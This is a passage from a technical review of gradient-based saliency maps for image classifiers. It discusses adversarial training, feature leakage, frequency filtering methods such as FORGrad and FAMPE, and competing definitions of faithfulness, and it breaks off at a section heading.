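However, a gradient that follows edges isn't necessarily smooth, because a thin outline has plenty of power at high frequencies. In the extreme case of a row with one bright pixel, 10000000, all Fourier coefficients have equal power, as they do on average for random noise. This row's expected frequency, excluding the constant term, is 2.29 cycles, compared with 1.29 for the block row 11110000. Adversarial training can therefore make a map much clearer without removing its high frequencies.

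*Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (Lunk, Garreau and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why robust maps are often sparse, with most values near zero. If an attacker can change every pixel by up to ε, the worst attack raises a locally linear loss by ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values. Training against this attack is therefore much like adding that sum to the loss as a penalty, and such penalties tend to push many values to zero.

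They prove a version of this for two-class networks with one hidden layer, using a close variant of adversarial training. As the training set and the network grow and the attack shrinks at suitable rates, the trained networks approach a classifier that has the smallest combination of average absolute gradient and complexity among those with the lowest possible loss. In experiments with deeper networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, larger attacks during training also gave sparser gradients.

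This effect seems specific to attacks that limit the change at each pixel. When Lunk and colleagues instead limited the total length of the change, adversarial training did not increase their scale-independent measure of sparsity. Other researchers have found clearer gradients with that kind of training too, so sparsity can't fully explain why robust maps look better.

Robust features don't guarantee a stable map either. Bhusal and colleagues found that adding random noise to the input changed the maps less when the network was adversarially trained. But relative output stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the network's scores, got worse. For the plain gradient, it rose from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 11.03 to 13.12 on small pictures of clothing, where lower is better for both. Adding a Gaussian blur inside the adversarially trained network lowered the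 clothing figure to 11.77.

Bhusal and colleagues conclude that robust networks' maps can fluctuate even when the output hardly changes. The measure, which divides the change in the map by the change in the scores, may exaggerate this problem because adversarial training is designed to reduce changes in the output. If a map changes by 30% while the scores change by 3, the ratio is 0.10. If robust training halves the map's change to 15% but cuts the change in scores to 1, the ratio rises to 0.15 even though the map is steadier.

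### DiffROAR

A map that looks clear to people may still rank the pixels badly. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested whether pixels with large gradients are more useful for classification than pixels with small ones. Their measure, DiffROAR, has four steps:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of each image by the size of the gradient.
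2. Make one copy of the dataset that keeps only the top k% of each image's pixels and another that keeps only the bottom k%, with all other pixels set to zero.
3. Train a new network of the same architecture on each copy.
4. Subtract the test accuracy on the bottom-ranked pixels from the test accuracy on the top-ranked ones.

If the new networks reach 70% accuracy with the top-ranked pixels and 60% with the bottom-ranked ones, DiffROAR is +10 points. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with the largest gradients are less useful than those with the smallest.

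| Dataset and network | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers), fully connected | positive | positive, and considerably higher |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing), fully connected | mostly no better than random | positive |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | negative when k is below 40% | positive |
| ImageNet-10 (ten broad classes), ResNet-18 | negative when k is below 40% | positive |

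Training with stronger attacks increased the scores on all four datasets. A standard network's gradient can be informative, as it was on SVHN, but on the two sets of ordinary photographs it was worse than a random ranking.

Like the retraining test of Kim and colleagues, DiffROAR doesn't measure what the original network used. The shape of the deleted region can also reveal the class. If a good map ranks a bird's pixels highest, keeping only the lowest-ranked pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. This could lower a good map's score, but it would also affect robust networks, and their scores were positive, so it probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

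### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

Nobody knows exactly which pixels of a photograph matter to a network, so Shah and colleagues built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which this is known. Each image stacks two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels. One contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, contains a square pattern of lines unrelated to the class. The digit is equally likely to be at the top or the bottom.

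Both standard and robust networks reached 99.99% accuracy. Setting the null block to zero changed almost no predictions, so the networks evidently relied on the digit. Yet the standard networks' gradients highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues propose that feature leakage causes this, meaning that the gradient for one image also highlights places where useful features appear in other images. To test this, they made a version with the digit always at the top. The gradients of standard networks then highlighted the digit and suppressed the null block. The change wasn't designed to make the networks robust, so a cleaner map doesn't necessarily mean more stable features.

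They also prove that leakage can occur in a simplified setting. In one version, each input has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, depending on the class, and the other nine are zero. The proof shows that, for very wide networks with one hidden layer, a classifier with the largest possible margin can have equally large gradients at all of the first five positions and zero gradients at the last five. A trained network with 10,000 hidden units behaved this way.

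A classifier that adds up the first five numbers does the same thing. Its gradient is 1 at all five positions, even though only one contains evidence in any given input. The gradient is correct, because evidence at any of those positions would change the score, but a viewer may think it shows where the evidence is.

The example also shows how leakage and unstable features can be connected. Suppose the signal is +1 and an attacker may change each number by up to 0.35. Lowering all five numbers by 0.35 takes the sum from 1 to −0.75, and most of that drop comes from the four positions that contained no evidence. A more robust classifier would count only the part of each number beyond ±0.35. After the attack, the signal is 0.65 and still contributes 0.30, while the other four numbers contribute nothing. This classifier's gradient on the original input is 1 at the signal and zero everywhere else.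 Shah and colleagues found the same change when they trained a network against attacks of this size.

The highlighted empty positions were therefore poor evidence of what the sum classifier had used, but they correctly showed where an attacker could add false evidence. The same may be true of grain in the background of a photograph if the object sometimes appears there in other training images. But leakage can't explain every case. The random patch that Kim and colleagues added to CIFAR-10 covered the same corner of every training image, so no useful feature ever appeared there.

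### Off-manifold robustness

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers a more general explanation. Realistic images make up a tiny part of all possible pixel arrays, and researchers often describe them as lying on a curved surface called the data manifold. On-manifold changes turn one realistic image into another, while off-manifold changes add patterns that realistic images don't contain.

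A simple example is a linear classifier with weights 2, 0, 2, 0 and so on, applied only to images made of pairs of equal pixels. The stripes in its gradient respond only to differences within a pair, which never occur in these images. The stripes therefore lie off the manifold, yet they make up half of the gradient's squared norm and all of the map's grain.

Srinivas and colleagues measure relative off-manifold robustness by adding noise to an image. They divide the average squared change in the output caused by the off-manifold part of the noise by the average squared change caused by all of it. For very small noise, the output changes by the product of the noise and the gradient, so this ratio equals the share of the squared gradient that lies off the manifold. In the example, both are 0.5. A network that is relatively insensitive to off-manifold, or unrealistic, changes must therefore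 have a gradient made up mostly of realistic ones.

They suggest that robust training removes the off-manifold part of the gradient first because doing so doesn't hurt accuracy. A penalty on the squared gradient can be split into an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part. Reducing the on-manifold part hurts accuracy because it makes the network less responsive to real differences between images.

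Experiments on CIFAR-10 were consistent with this. Networks with little or no robust training were more sensitive to off-manifold changes than to on-manifold ones. As the researchers strengthened robust training, off-manifold sensitivity fell while on-manifold sensitivity stayed roughly constant. Eventually both fell, and accuracy dropped steeply. The pattern was similar for three training methods.

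The researchers also compared each network's gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator that estimates how to make an image more realistic. The similarity was highest at an intermediate level of robustness, and the researchers call networks beyond that level excessively robust. These networks' gradients no longer resemble what people see in the image, so an unclear map can also come from a classifier that is too stable to distinguish the classes well.

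These results depend on how well the researchers estimated the manifold. They used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. Autoencoders often lose fine texture, so some patterns counted as off-manifold may have been real details.

### Where adversarial changes lie in the spectrum

*A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) found that the spatial frequencies of the small changes that fool a classifier depend on the dataset, which suggests that unstable features are not always fine-grained. For standard networks trained on CIFAR-10, the gradients under attack were strongest at high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted them lower. On ImageNet and its reduced version, TinyImageNet, the gradients were already at low to middle frequencies before adversarial training. The results were similar with another architecture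 and with resized photographs, so the researchers attribute the difference to the data.

The datasets also differed in which frequencies were useful. When the researchers removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies during training, accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Networks may therefore be vulnerable at roughly the frequencies they use to classify images, whether high or low.

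"Low" covers a wide range of frequencies in this study because the researchers use the 64 wave patterns that fit into a block of 8 by 8 pixels and call half of them low. On a photograph 224 pixels wide, the lowest frequency above zero is 14 cycles per image, and the low half includes some waves of up to 98 cycles. A gradient map with most of its power in this half could still look quite fine-grained.

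*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) applied low-pass filters to natural and adversarial images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and found that the gap in accuracy between them grew as the filter let more high frequencies through. This may not mean that high frequencies are especially unstable, because a wider filter also lets through more of the adversarial change in total. The gap could grow even if the change had equal power at every frequency.

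A more direct test is to confine the attack to one frequency band. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) did this with vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Low-frequency and high-frequency attacks were both highly effective.

In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (May 2026), Shao, Ren and colleagues tested whether relying on lower frequencies makes networks robust. They started with neurally guided networks, which learn to classify photographs while also matching recordings of human brain activity. These networks had been more robust when guided by later areas of the brain's object-recognition pathway than by earlier ones.

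To estimate which frequencies each network relied on, the researchers measured the spectrum of the image changes that fooled it. Across the guided and comparison networks, the changes that fooled more robust networks tended to have more power below 3.5 cycles per image (correlation 0.87) and between 28 and 56 cycles (0.98), a band that earlier work had found critical for human object recognition. They tended to have less power between 56 and 112 cycles (−0.81). These correlations alone would suggest that networks become robust by relying less on fine detail.

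The researchers then trained new networks to rely more on particular frequencies. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they scrambled the phases of all the other frequencies, which keeps their power but destroys the patterns they form. Measurements of the spectrum confirmed that the networks' reliance had shifted as intended.

Favouring the band from 28 to 56 cycles made the networks less robust, despite the correlation of 0.98. Favouring low frequencies improved robustness slightly at best, even though it shifted the spectrum much more than neural guidance had. Favouring both bands together also reduced robustness. Shao and colleagues conclude that the change in frequency is probably a by-product of learning more human-like representations and not the main cause of robustness. If so, a smoother gradient may accompany more stable features, but training a network to use lower frequencies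 won't reliably make its features more stable.

### How much of a warning is fine grain?

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues showed that changing a network's gradients can make it more robust. Training transformers to concentrate their gradients on the edges in each image made them significantly more robust, without any penalty on the size of the gradients. Penalizing the size worked even better. Under a standard set of attacks that changed each pixel by at most 4/255, the resulting transformer classified 51.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 56.1% after adversarial training and 0% after standard training.

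The penalty failed on a ResNet-50 with rectifiers but worked when the researchers replaced the rectifiers with smooth activation functions. Here, an unstable map makes it harder to stabilize the features. If the gradient can jump after a tiny change to the image, making it small at the original image doesn't guarantee that it is small nearby.

The gradient's size may be a better sign of instability than how fine-grained it is. The absolute values of the loss gradient added up to 3,892 on average for a standard Swin transformer, compared with 37 for an adversarially trained one. Within the adversarially trained network, the average was 11 for images on which an attack failed and 76 for those on which it succeeded. Attribution maps usually don't show gradient size because software rescales each map to the same brightness range. Size is also an imperfect guide, since the loss gradient shrinks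 when the network is very confident.

A tiny change to an image can flip a prediction if the gradient is large enough. Suppose the predicted class leads by 5 points. If the absolute values of that lead's gradient add up to 3,000, then under a linear approximation, changing each pixel by 0.0017, less than half a step on the 0–255 scale, could erase the lead. If they add up to 50, each pixel would have to change by 0.1, or about 25 steps. The maps of these two gradients could look identical after rescaling.

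A noise-like gradient is therefore a reasonable warning about a whole classifier, especially when comparing it with another version of the same architecture. But the warning adds little for a classifier with standard training, because we would already expect it to be vulnerable. All three standard ImageNet networks that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues list had 0% accuracy under attack.

Fine grain is much less informative about individual pixels. A bright speckle may mark an unstable feature, but it may also mark a pixel that max pooling happened to select, or a place where objects appear in other images. ArgLens doesn't reliably distinguish these cases. The smoothness of Grad-CAM and RISE maps comes from the method, so it isn't evidence that the features are stable. A more direct check is to search for a small change within the highlighted region that flips the prediction. Finding one proves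 that the evidence there is unstable, but the search may fail only because it was too weak.

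## Does removing high frequencies make a map more faithful?

A low-pass filter can smooth almost any gradient map, but researchers disagree about whether it also makes the map more faithful. Muzellec and colleagues found that filtering usually improves insertion and deletion scores, especially on ResNet-50. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues count smoothing as a loss of faithfulness, because a smoothed map describes a smoother function than the classifier. Both groups can be right about the same map because they mean different things by "faithful".

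### How FORGrad works

Muzellec and colleagues call their method FORGrad, short for "Fourier reparation of the gradients". It has four steps:

1. Compute the input gradient and take its two-dimensional Fourier transform.
2. Remove the frequencies above a cut-off.
3. Transform the result back into an array of pixels.
4. Give this filtered gradient to an attribution method in place of the original. SmoothGrad, for example, then averages filtered gradients.

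The researchers choose one cut-off for each combination of network and attribution method. They compute maps for 1,280 ImageNet photographs at a range of cut-offs, including no filtering, and keep the cut-off whose maps have the highest average insertion score minus deletion score. They then test it on other photographs.

The reported cut-offs range from 224 cycles per image (no filtering) down to 0. A row of 224 pixels can hold only 112 cycles, so each cut-off is probably the width of the block of coefficients that the filter keeps, which is twice the highest frequency. In one example, the map was speckled at a cut-off of 220, formed larger patches at 80, highlighted the key parts of the object at 10 and became too diffuse at 5. If the cut-offs are widths, a cut-off of 10 keeps frequencies up to about 5 cycles per image, not far above the maximum of 3.5 for a 7-by-7 grid.

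Wróbel and colleagues also describe one step of DAVE as low-pass filtering. But that step averages over noisy copies of the input, so it acts on function frequency, whereas FORGrad acts directly on spatial frequency.

### Results on ResNet-50

The scores below are the insertion score minus the deletion score, so higher is better. VarGrad works like SmoothGrad but takes the variance of the gradients over noisy copies of the image instead of their average.

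| Method | Unfiltered | With FORGrad | Seconds per 100 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.89 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 | 0.31 | 41 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 | 0.37 | 48 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.31 | 0.35 | 7 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.36 | 0.36 | 41 |
| VarGrad | 0.36 | 0.35 | 41 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | – | 5 |
| Occlusion | 0.20 | – | 368 |
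| RISE | 0.41 | – | 626 |

RISE still has the best score, but it takes about 700 times as long as the filtered plain gradient. Filtered SmoothGrad has the next-best score and takes about a thirteenth as long as RISE.

Smoothness alone doesn't guarantee a good score. Occlusion maps are among the smoothest, but they scored about the same as the unfiltered gradient. Filtering didn't improve the scores of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which were already at 0.36. Squared values can't cancel, so these methods may already convert rapid oscillations in the gradient into a map of where the gradient is large.

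### Filtering the gradient or the finished map

Muzellec and colleagues also tried filtering the finished map instead of the gradient. The plain gradient scored 0.28 either way, but filtering the map gave lower scores than filtering the gradient for SmoothGrad (0.32 versus 0.37) and Integrated Gradients (0.26 versus 0.31).

Most maps drop the gradient's signs by taking absolute values, so it matters whether filtering comes before or after that step. Suppose a row of eight pixels has the gradient 1, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0, 0, 0, because the classifier responds to a fine stripe in the left half. If we average neighbouring pixels in pairs, the stripe cancels and the row is zero everywhere. If we take absolute values first, the row becomes 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, and averaging doesn't change it. Filtering the gradient first therefore removes both the fine texture and any trace of where it was. If a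 classifier recognises a lawn by its blades of grass, FORGrad with a low cut-off would remove the lawn from the map.

Filtering the finished map worked less well on ResNet-50 than we would expect if the grain mostly marked where useful fine texture is. This is modest evidence that the grain carries little information that these scores can detect.

Another possible reason applies to Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. FORGrad filters the gradient before these methods multiply it by the photograph, or by the photograph's difference from a baseline. The photograph's edges therefore stay sharp in the map, whereas filtering the finished map blurs them too. For both methods, the version with more fine detail scored better.

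### Other networks and an independent test

The effect was weaker on a vision transformer. Filtering raised the plain gradient's score from 0.09 to 0.10 and left gradient times input at 0.16. SmoothGrad improved more, from 0.11 to 0.17, and Integrated Gradients rose from 0.19 to 0.21 and became the best method on that network. Muzellec and colleagues suggest that filtering helped less because the transformer's gradients are already smoother.

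Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2025), in *LibraGrad*, trace the poor gradient explanations of transformers to imbalances in how gradients flow back through the network. Their method removes some backward paths and rescales others without changing the predictions. If they are right, transformer maps have a problem that a spatial filter isn't designed to fix.

On ConvNeXt, filtering raised the plain gradient's score from −0.01 to 0.06 but lowered Integrated Gradients' score from 0.11 to 0.07, and no filtered method matched RISE's 0.13. The search for a cut-off could have left Integrated Gradients unfiltered, so unless the reported drop is a misprint, the cut-off that worked best on the tuning photographs made its maps worse on new ones.

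In an independent test, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) report much smaller gains. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, FORGrad raised the plain gradient's score from 0.294 to 0.308 and Integrated Gradients' score from 0.374 to 0.407. They label these scores ResNet-50, but the unfiltered ones equal their averages over four networks, and their score for the unfiltered plain gradient on ResNet-50 alone is 0.396. FORGrad helped a little if the filtered scores are also averages, but if they are for ResNet-50 alone, it lowered the plain gradient's score by almost 0.09.

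### A threshold tuned on its own test

FORGrad picks the cut-off that maximises insertion minus deletion, and the same score then serves as evidence that the maps are more faithful. If smoother maps score higher even when they are no more faithful, testing on new photographs won't reveal the problem. It can only show whether the cut-off was overfitted to the tuning photographs, and there is little risk of that when the search sets a single number.

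Muzellec and colleagues found that the best cut-off for insertion minus deletion was not always the best one for μFidelity, a metric that hides random sets of pixels and measures how well the total attribution of the hidden pixels correlates with the drop in the classifier's score. At the cut-offs they had chosen, μFidelity barely changed, going from 0.40 to 0.39 for the plain gradient and from 0.45 to 0.44 for SmoothGrad.

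The filtered maps usually changed less when the researchers added noise to the photograph, even though the researchers had not tuned the cut-off to achieve this. However, we would expect a smoother map to change less whether or not it is correct.

The size of the gain also depends on what replaces the missing pixels. When the researchers used random noise instead of zeros, SmoothGrad's gain shrank from 0.14 to 0.03 and that of Integrated Gradients from 0.07 to 0.01. The plain gradient still gained about 0.1, entirely because its insertion score rose from 0.27 to 0.37. Its deletion score got slightly worse, from 0.08 to 0.09, and deletion also got worse for four of the other six gradient methods. With noise as the replacement, filtering made the maps better at finding pixels that are sufficient for a prediction, but no better at finding pixels that are necessary for it.

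### Frequency preferences of the scores

To find out whether the tests favour certain frequencies, Muzellec and colleagues scored maps that contain no information about the classifier. They placed a smooth blob at a random position in an empty map, then made a high-frequency version by scattering the blob's pixels over the whole map.

| Map | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion | μFidelity |
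|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.316 | 0.127 | 0.189 | 0.39 |
| Random blob | 0.187 | 0.205 | −0.018 | 0.14 |
| The same pixels, scattered | 0.179 | 0.138 | 0.041 | 0.31 |

Scattering the pixels more than doubled μFidelity. RISE, the best method by insertion minus deletion, has a μFidelity of 0.34, barely above that of the scattered random map. The researchers conclude that μFidelity is biased towards maps with high frequencies, which would explain why filtering didn't improve the score.

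They see no apparent bias in insertion minus deletion, but scattering raised that score too, by 0.059. The whole increase came from deletion, since insertion got slightly worse. The plain gradient's deletion score is only 0.011 better than that of scattered random pixels, so a good deletion score for a speckled map is weak evidence that the map is right.

This bias favours fine-grained maps, so it can't explain why FORGrad's scores went up. If anything, it would have lowered them. Still, random maps don't show how the tests score a map that already highlights the right region. Suppose two maps both rank the pixels of an animal's head highest, one in a solid patch and the other in scattered dots. A tenth of a 224-by-224 image is about 5,000 pixels. As a solid square, they would contain thousands of intact 3-by-3 blocks, from which a convolutional network could recognise texture. If they were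 scattered at random over the whole image, the chance that any given block was complete would be one in a billion. Insertion could therefore give the smooth map a higher score even if both maps had found the same evidence.

The replacement for the missing pixels can even decide whether a smooth or a fine-grained method wins. Møller and colleagues compared RISE with Integrated Gradients on ConvNeXt. With blurring for insertion and zeros for deletion, Integrated Gradients won by 0.332 to 0.253. When they used the same replacement in both tests, RISE won each time:

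| Replacement | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Blur for insertion, zeros for deletion | 0.253 | 0.332 |
| Noise for both | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Zeros for both | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Blur for both | 0.198 | 0.160 |

The ranking of methods also depends on the network. With blurring for insertion and zeros for deletion, RISE scored much higher than Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50 and VGG16, but Integrated Gradients scored higher on the vision transformer, by 0.456 to 0.336. Møller and colleagues suggest that a bias towards connected regions helps on some convolutional networks but hurts on networks that split the image into patches.

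They also trained a network to produce maps that maximise these scores directly, and it came first on three of their four classifiers. In their examples, its maps often followed thin structures, such as the outline of a hammer's head, where other methods that hide parts of the image highlighted a broad area. So the smoothest maps don't necessarily score highest.

Removing patches instead of single pixels could also change the ranking. Suppose eight pixels contribute 5, 0, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 and 0 to a score of 11. A fine-grained map shows these values exactly, while a smooth map averages each neighboring pair and shows 2.5, 2.5, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0 and 0.

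- If the test removes single pixels, the fine-grained map starts with the 5 and leaves scores of 6, 3 and 0. The smooth map starts with the two 3s and leaves 8, 5 and 0, which is worse.
- If the test removes pairs, ranked by their highest pixel, the fine-grained map leaves 6 and then 0. The smooth map leaves 5 and then 0, which is better.

In practice, the choice may matter less, since the trends that Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour found on ResNet-50 also held with patches.

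### A middle cut-off for video

Lin, Bao and colleagues (2021) had already found, in *Gradient Frequency Modulation for Visually Explaining Video Understanding Models*, that it is possible to remove too many high frequencies. They adapted the optimised masks of Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi to video classifiers. At each optimisation step, they split the gradient used to update the mask into frequencies along its height, width and time, and kept only a chosen share of the lowest ones.

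The evaluation measured how well the masks overlapped with boxes people drew around the relevant object in cooking videos. The cut-off is the share of frequencies kept along each of the three axes.

| Cut-off | Overlap, % |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55.5 |
| 0.2 | 58.8 |
| 0.3 | 61.9 |
| 0.4 | 61.9 |
| 0.5 | 62.9 |
| 0.6 | 62.7 |
| 0.7 | 67.8 |
| 0.8 | 63.5 |
| No filter | 58.0 |

A cut-off of 0.7 on each of three axes keeps about a third of all coefficients. The peak at 0.7 is a single value well above its neighbours, so its exact position may be partly chance, but the masks were clearly worse at both ends of the range. Because the filter also smooths over time, we can't determine the best spatial cut-off from this result.

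To test faithfulness, which overlap with a box doesn't measure, Lin and colleagues also showed the classifier only the part of the video that the mask kept. At the 0.7 cut-off, the classifier was right 44.4% of the time with the filter and 43.4% without it, although the filter raised overlap by almost ten points. Grad-CAM's maps had less than half the overlap, at 27.2%, but the classifier was right 48.0% of the time with them. The researchers acknowledge that their filter can make a mask easier to interpret but less faithful. In one gymnastics video, the classifier's confidence was 1.0 with the unfiltered mask and 0.85 with the filtered one.

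On another set of videos, the best setting for the same classifier kept the lowest half and the highest fifth of the frequencies. It raised accuracy from 61.7% to 73.4%, which suggests that some of the highest frequencies are worth keeping.

### FAMPE

Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer*, found that some networks favour high frequencies. Their method, FAMPE, alters a photograph in ten steps to lower the classifier's confidence in its label. At each step, it scores each pixel by multiplying the pixel's change by its gradient, averaged over 20 randomly altered variants of the image.

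FAMPE makes a variant of the image by splitting its spectrum into a low band, which holds 90% of the energy excluding the constant component, and a high band, which holds the rest. It multiplies both bands by random factors, then weights the low band by α and the high band by 1 − α, so only the high band remains at α = 0 and only the low band at α = 1. The researchers tested 11 values of α on 1,000 ImageNet photographs for each of five networks.

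| Network | Best α | Insertion at α = 0 | Insertion at best α | Insertion at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxViT-T | 0.1 | 0.429 | 0.442 | 0.357 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.4 | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.406 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.7 | 0.253 | 0.358 | 0.334 |
| VGG-16 | 0.8 | 0.218 | 0.291 | 0.276 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8 | 0.320 | 0.503 | 0.469 |

All five networks did best with a mix of both bands. MaxViT-T and Inception-v3 did best with more weight on the high band, and the other three did best with more weight on the low band. This split doesn't follow network type, since MaxViT-T and ViT-B/16 are both transformers but are in different groups.

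These results don't directly contradict FORGrad, because α filters the images at which FAMPE computes gradients, not the gradients themselves. At α = 0.1, the network's input is a photograph with its low frequencies at a tenth of their usual strength and its high frequencies at nine tenths. This input is something like a drawing of the photograph's edges, and the gradient there can still contain any frequency. But FAMPE shows that favouring low frequencies isn't a safe general rule for improving insertion scores.

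FAMPE also shows the risk of tuning a method on the test used to judge it. When Yavari and colleagues chose α separately for each photograph, using a quick version of the insertion test, insertion scores rose on all five networks. But agreement with boxes around the object improved in only three of ten comparisons and got worse in one. Yavari and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the insertion scores wrong, because a faithful map may highlight context outside the box. They still recommend an independent check for any method tuned on insertion.

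### The explanation gap

Mehrpanah and colleagues start from the idea that a smoothing method in effect explains a smoother stand-in for the classifier. If f is the classifier's score and f̃ is the stand-in, the explanation gap is

G = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx,

the squared difference between the two gradients, added up over all pixels and over the images in the dataset. The plain gradient uses no stand-in, so its gap is always zero.

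For SmoothGrad, the stand-in is the average score over noisy copies of the image, because averaging the gradients gives the gradient of that average score. In the example pixel with a slow and a fast component, the plain slope at mid-grey was 18.8, and SmoothGrad with a noise scale of 0.1 gave 5.2. That pixel contributes 13.7², or about 187, to the gap.

The definition also applies to FORGrad. If we filter the high frequencies out of every change to the photograph before the classifier scores it, the gradient of the score at the original photograph is exactly FORGrad's filtered gradient. The gap is then the power that the filter removed, up to a scaling factor. It therefore widens with every frequency that FORGrad discards, even if insertion scores improve.

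For example, filtering the weights 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 leaves a gap of 8, half of the gradient's squared length. But no test on images made up of pairs of equal pixels could show what is missing.

### Change in expected frequency as a proxy

Mehrpanah and colleagues use the absolute change in expected frequency between the plain gradient and the method's map as a proxy for the gap, because the stand-in is often implicit. They base this proxy on the argument that smoothing mainly affects high function frequencies, which they link to high spatial frequencies through the spectral-tail theorem.

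| | Small network, rectifiers | Small network, smoothed rectifiers | ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected frequency of plain gradient | 0.390 | 0.202 | 0.263 | 0.222 |
| Change with SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.005 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Change with Integrated Gradients | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Change with guided backpropagation | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| Change with Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.025 | 0.130 | 0.041 |

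On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM roughly halves the expected frequency, from 0.263 to 0.133, and has by far the largest gap on this measure. Guided backpropagation raises the frequency to 0.294, so a change in frequency doesn't always mean smoothing.

Training the small network with smoothed rectifiers lowers the plain gradient's expected frequency to 0.202, compared with 0.286 for SmoothGrad on the original network. Mehrpanah and colleagues present this as a way to get smooth maps without a gap. It could help someone who is still choosing a network. But any network's plain gradient has zero gap by definition, and a smooth map of the new network doesn't explain the original one.

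The proxy can miss serious errors because expected frequency ignores position. If a classifier uses only the left half of a row, its gradient might be 11110000. A method that returned 00001111 would highlight exactly the wrong pixels, but the proxy would be zero because both rows have an expected frequency of 1.29. The actual squared difference is 8, twice what a row of zeros would give. Mehrpanah and colleagues list this insensitivity to shifts as an advantage, but it is a weakness in a measure of faithfulness.

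For the same reason, the low values for Integrated Gradients mean only that its maps and the plain gradient have a similar average frequency, not that the maps are close to the gradient.

The proxy can also exaggerate differences, because the researchers replace gradient values with their ranks before measuring frequency. A gradient that alternates between 1.00 and 1.01 therefore gets the same expected frequency as one that alternates between 0 and 1. Smoothing the first gradient would greatly change its expected frequency, even though its values would barely change.

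The proxy is unnecessary for SmoothGrad. The method's output is the stand-in's gradient, so researchers could measure the gap directly by subtracting that output from the plain gradient and squaring the difference, with some random error because the number of noisy copies is limited. The same is true of FORGrad. These measurements would also show how well the proxy tracks the real gap. It is less clear what to subtract for Grad-CAM, because its map is a weighted sum of feature maps and not the gradient of any obvious function of the pixels.

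### Two meanings of faithfulness

Muzellec and colleagues consider a map faithful if it ranks pixels by how much removing them changes the prediction, while Mehrpanah and colleagues consider it faithful if it matches the derivative of the real classifier. These criteria can rank two maps in opposite orders. Suppose the score is A + 0.02 sin(100B), where A and B are pixel values between 0 and 1. The derivative is 1 for A and can be as large as 2 for B. Where B's derivative is 2, the plain gradient ranks B first and has an explanation gap of zero. But setting B to zero can change the score by at most 0.02, while setting A to zero can change it by up to 1. SmoothGrad with a noise scale of 0.1 would reduce B's attribution to almost nothing, so it would rank the pixels correctly for deletion but have an explanation gap of 4.

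Which map is better depends on the question. Here we would use SmoothGrad to find out which parts of a photograph the prediction was based on, and the plain gradient to find out whether an almost invisible change could alter the score.

The groups also disagree about whether the discarded frequencies describe anything the classifier uses in ordinary photographs, which experiments could settle. Muzellec and colleagues' error test with the linear approximation doesn't settle it, because they didn't report the spatial pattern of their changes. A better test would add and remove fine patterns at the strength they have in real photographs. If the full gradient predicted the resulting scores better than the filtered one, FORGrad would be discarding evidence. If the full gradient did better only for changes far weaker than the detail in real photographs, the discarded frequencies would describe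 the classifier's sensitivity but little of the evidence it normally uses.

Researchers could also run FORGrad on a classifier trained to distinguish two fine textures with the same average colour. Low-pass filtering the gradient should remove most of the evidence. If the best-scoring cut-off were still low, the insertion-minus-deletion score would be rewarding smoothness itself. If the gradient scored best unfiltered, we would have more reason to trust the low cut-offs selected for ResNet-50.

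## How can one tell which image frequencies a classifier relies on?

To tell which frequencies a classifier relies on, it is better to change the frequencies in the image itself, or to differentiate the classifier's score with respect to them, than to inspect an attribution map. An attribution map can show that a dog's head mattered, but not whether the classifier used the texture of the fur, the outline of the ears or the overall shape of the head, because all three occupy the same pixels. How smooth or fine-grained the map looks doesn't show this either, because that depends heavily on the attribution method and the network's architecture.

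In *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models*, Garity, Fel and colleagues (2024) computed the expected frequency of gradient-based attribution maps for over 150 networks and treated it as a measure of how much each network uses high-frequency features. More accurate networks had lower values, and transformers had slightly lower values than convolutional networks of equal accuracy. But max pooling adds high-frequency content to the gradients of many convolutional networks, and most transformers don't have it, so the difference between transformers and convolutional networks could arise even if both used the same features.

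Each wave in an image has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. The phases determine where crests line up to form edges. In their other experiment, Garity and colleagues exchanged phases between photographs and found that more accurate networks relied more on phase, though even the best reached only about half of human performance. They exchanged the phases of all frequencies at once, so the experiment can't show which frequencies a network relies on.

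### Removing one frequency at a time

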